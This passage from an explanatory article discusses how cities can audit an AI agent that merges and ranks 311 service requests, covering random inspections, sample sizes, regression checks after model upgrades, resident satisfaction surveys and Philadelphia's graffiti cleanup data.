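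An older study by Brian Hamel and Derek Holliday, then graduate students at UCLA, covered more than 6 million 311 calls in seven cities. According to the magazine Governing, a 1% increase in neighborhood income was associated with a wait 0.16 days shorter. If the relationship held over larger differences, a neighborhood with 20% higher income would wait about three days less. For many types of complaint, though, poorer neighborhoods got a faster response than richer ones. Neither this study nor Jain's can detect a neighborhood that gets little service because few people there call.

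### Inspect a random sample

To find the agent's mistakes, inspectors have to visit places it would not have sent them. They should check a random sample of merged reports, of reports near the bottom of the ranking, and of streets with no reports. They need to go quickly, since a crew or a neighbor may fix the problem within days. Visiting the location in a merged report would show whether it described a separate problem. For a heat complaint, inspectors should go to the apartment named in the merged report, not the neighbor's.

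Checking a small sample will reveal only large problems. If inspectors check 100 merged reports and find five false merges, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. If they check 200 and find none, it could still be as high as 1.5%. To reliably distinguish a neighborhood with 5% false merges from one with 10%, a city would need about 430 checks in each. Most cities would have to collect these checks over many months or compare larger districts.

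Streets with no reports need more visits if the problem is rare. If one tree in 1,000 has a hanging limb, an inspector who checks 500 trees at random has a 39% chance of finding at least one. Random visits therefore work better for common problems, such as litter, potholes and graffiti, than for rare ones.

San Francisco already collects suitable data for some of these. Its Controller's Office surveys streets and sidewalks across the city for litter, dumping, graffiti and feces, and the office's *311 service requests by neighborhood* compares the survey with residents' reports. If a neighborhood scores badly in the survey but sends few reports, its residents probably under-report.

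Crews who already visit streets on a schedule could do some of the checking. A New York parks official testified in January 2025 that routine pruning covers a seventh of the trees in each community board every year, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Overview of tree maintenance process and plans for new forestry management system* (2025). If the pruning crews recorded every hazard they found, the department could check which ones residents had reported and compare the results across boroughs. It would have to spot-check the crews' records, given what the 2014 audit found.

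Cameras may cover more streets at a lower cost. Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces* describes two cities that use cameras and AI to look for abandoned cars, code violations and similar problems. Street cameras can't detect indoor problems such as a cold apartment. Where they lead to citations instead of repairs, residents of the neighborhoods they cover most may not feel better served.

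### Repeat the audit after every change

A new model, prompt or matching threshold can change who gets served even if the rest of the system stays the same. A city can keep a fixed set of old reports, run each new version on it before release, and compare the categories, matches and rankings by neighborhood. This costs the city little and catches sudden changes, but it misses problems that the old reports don't contain, such as a new type of complaint or an app that has changed how people describe things.

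An upgrade that makes the ranking more accurate needs the same check. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derive a rule for how the relative gap D between two groups grows when a public service can help only a small share of those who need it:

D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

Here t is the cutoff for getting help, which rises with scarcity, ρ is how accurately the system ranks people, and Δ is the underlying difference between the groups. If Δ is 0.5 and an upgrade raises ρ from 0.6 to 0.9, the gap grows by about 16% when t is 1 and about 35% when t is 2. The researchers tested the rule in simulations and on data from Canadian child welfare and US cancer care.

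A wider gap in service between neighborhoods after an upgrade isn't necessarily a mistake. If one neighborhood really has more dangerous trees, a more accurate ranking should send more crews there. But the gap could also widen because the model has become better at predicting who complains. Comparing service across neighborhoods for incidents that inspectors rated equally risky would help to distinguish the two cases.

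The city should also repeat the audit on a regular schedule, because service can shift even when the software hasn't changed. A budget cut, a storm or many retirements among inspectors can change who waits longest. If one of these happens around the time of an upgrade, auditors could wrongly blame the new model for the shift, unless the city also runs the old version on the new reports.

### What residents' ratings add

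New York City's Local Law 13 of 2025, which Council Member Eric Dinowitz presented as a bill in 2024, requires 311 to survey customers after it considers a request resolved, complete or closed, and to let them ask to reopen it. The average satisfaction score was 36 out of 100 when the city launched a public dashboard of the results, according to *NYC 311 Releases Resolution Satisfaction Dashboard (RSAT)* (2025), a release from Dinowitz's office.

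A survey like this can identify reports that were closed before the problem was fixed, which make response times look better. In the example with 300 reports, 200 people would receive a survey while their problem was still days from repair. If many of them gave a low rating or asked the city to reopen the report, the city would have evidence that the agent's fast closures did not reflect fast repairs. The city could compare requests to reopen by neighborhood and check whether they are more common after the agent closes a report as a duplicate.

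The score of 36 is harder to interpret. The release gives no response rate and doesn't describe who answers, and angry people may be more likely to reply than satisfied ones. The dashboard gives scores by type of request, which doesn't show whether residents of one neighborhood are less satisfied than those of another. Even a breakdown by neighborhood would leave out anyone who never contacted 311. In Boston, lower-income communities and communities of color use 311 less than whiter, wealthier ones, according to Harvard Kennedy School, so a survey of users there would underrepresent them. People who have come to expect little may also rate the same service higher.

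### Philadelphia's good result

A more positive analysis of Philadelphia, *The City Agencies Serving All Philadelphians Well* (Jain, October 2026), covers requests handled by the Community Life Improvement Programs (CLIP), the city agency that removes graffiti and deals with vacant lots and similar problems. Jain concludes that these requests show a city can provide good and timely service everywhere, although in July he had listed CLIP among the departments where most differences in service arise. The new result is a good reason to examine each department separately, since one agency can serve neighborhoods fairly even when there is a citywide gap.

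The analysis starts from 311 tickets, so it can't detect problems that nobody reported. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 walls with graffiti. Residents report 80 of the walls in the first and 20 in the second, and crews clean every reported wall in five days. Service would look identical in the tickets, although the first neighborhood would still have 20 dirty walls and the second would have 80.

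CLIP may have avoided this, because its crews don't rely on complaints alone. Carlton Williams, who directs the city's Clean and Green Initiatives, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that staff go out looking for problems because "everyone doesn't submit complaints." CLIP removed graffiti from more than 143,000 properties and street fixtures in 2025, according to the City of Philadelphia's *Community Life Improvement Programs* pamphlet. The service could be even more equal than the tickets suggest if crews found many of those themselves in neighborhoods where few people call, or less equal if they mostly worked near addresses that residents had already reported.

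Philadelphia could check whether graffiti cleanup has shifted between neighborhoods by recording where each cleanup took place and whether someone reported the graffiti or a crew found it. The city would also need to survey some randomly chosen blocks, because a list of cleanups doesn't include the graffiti that remains.
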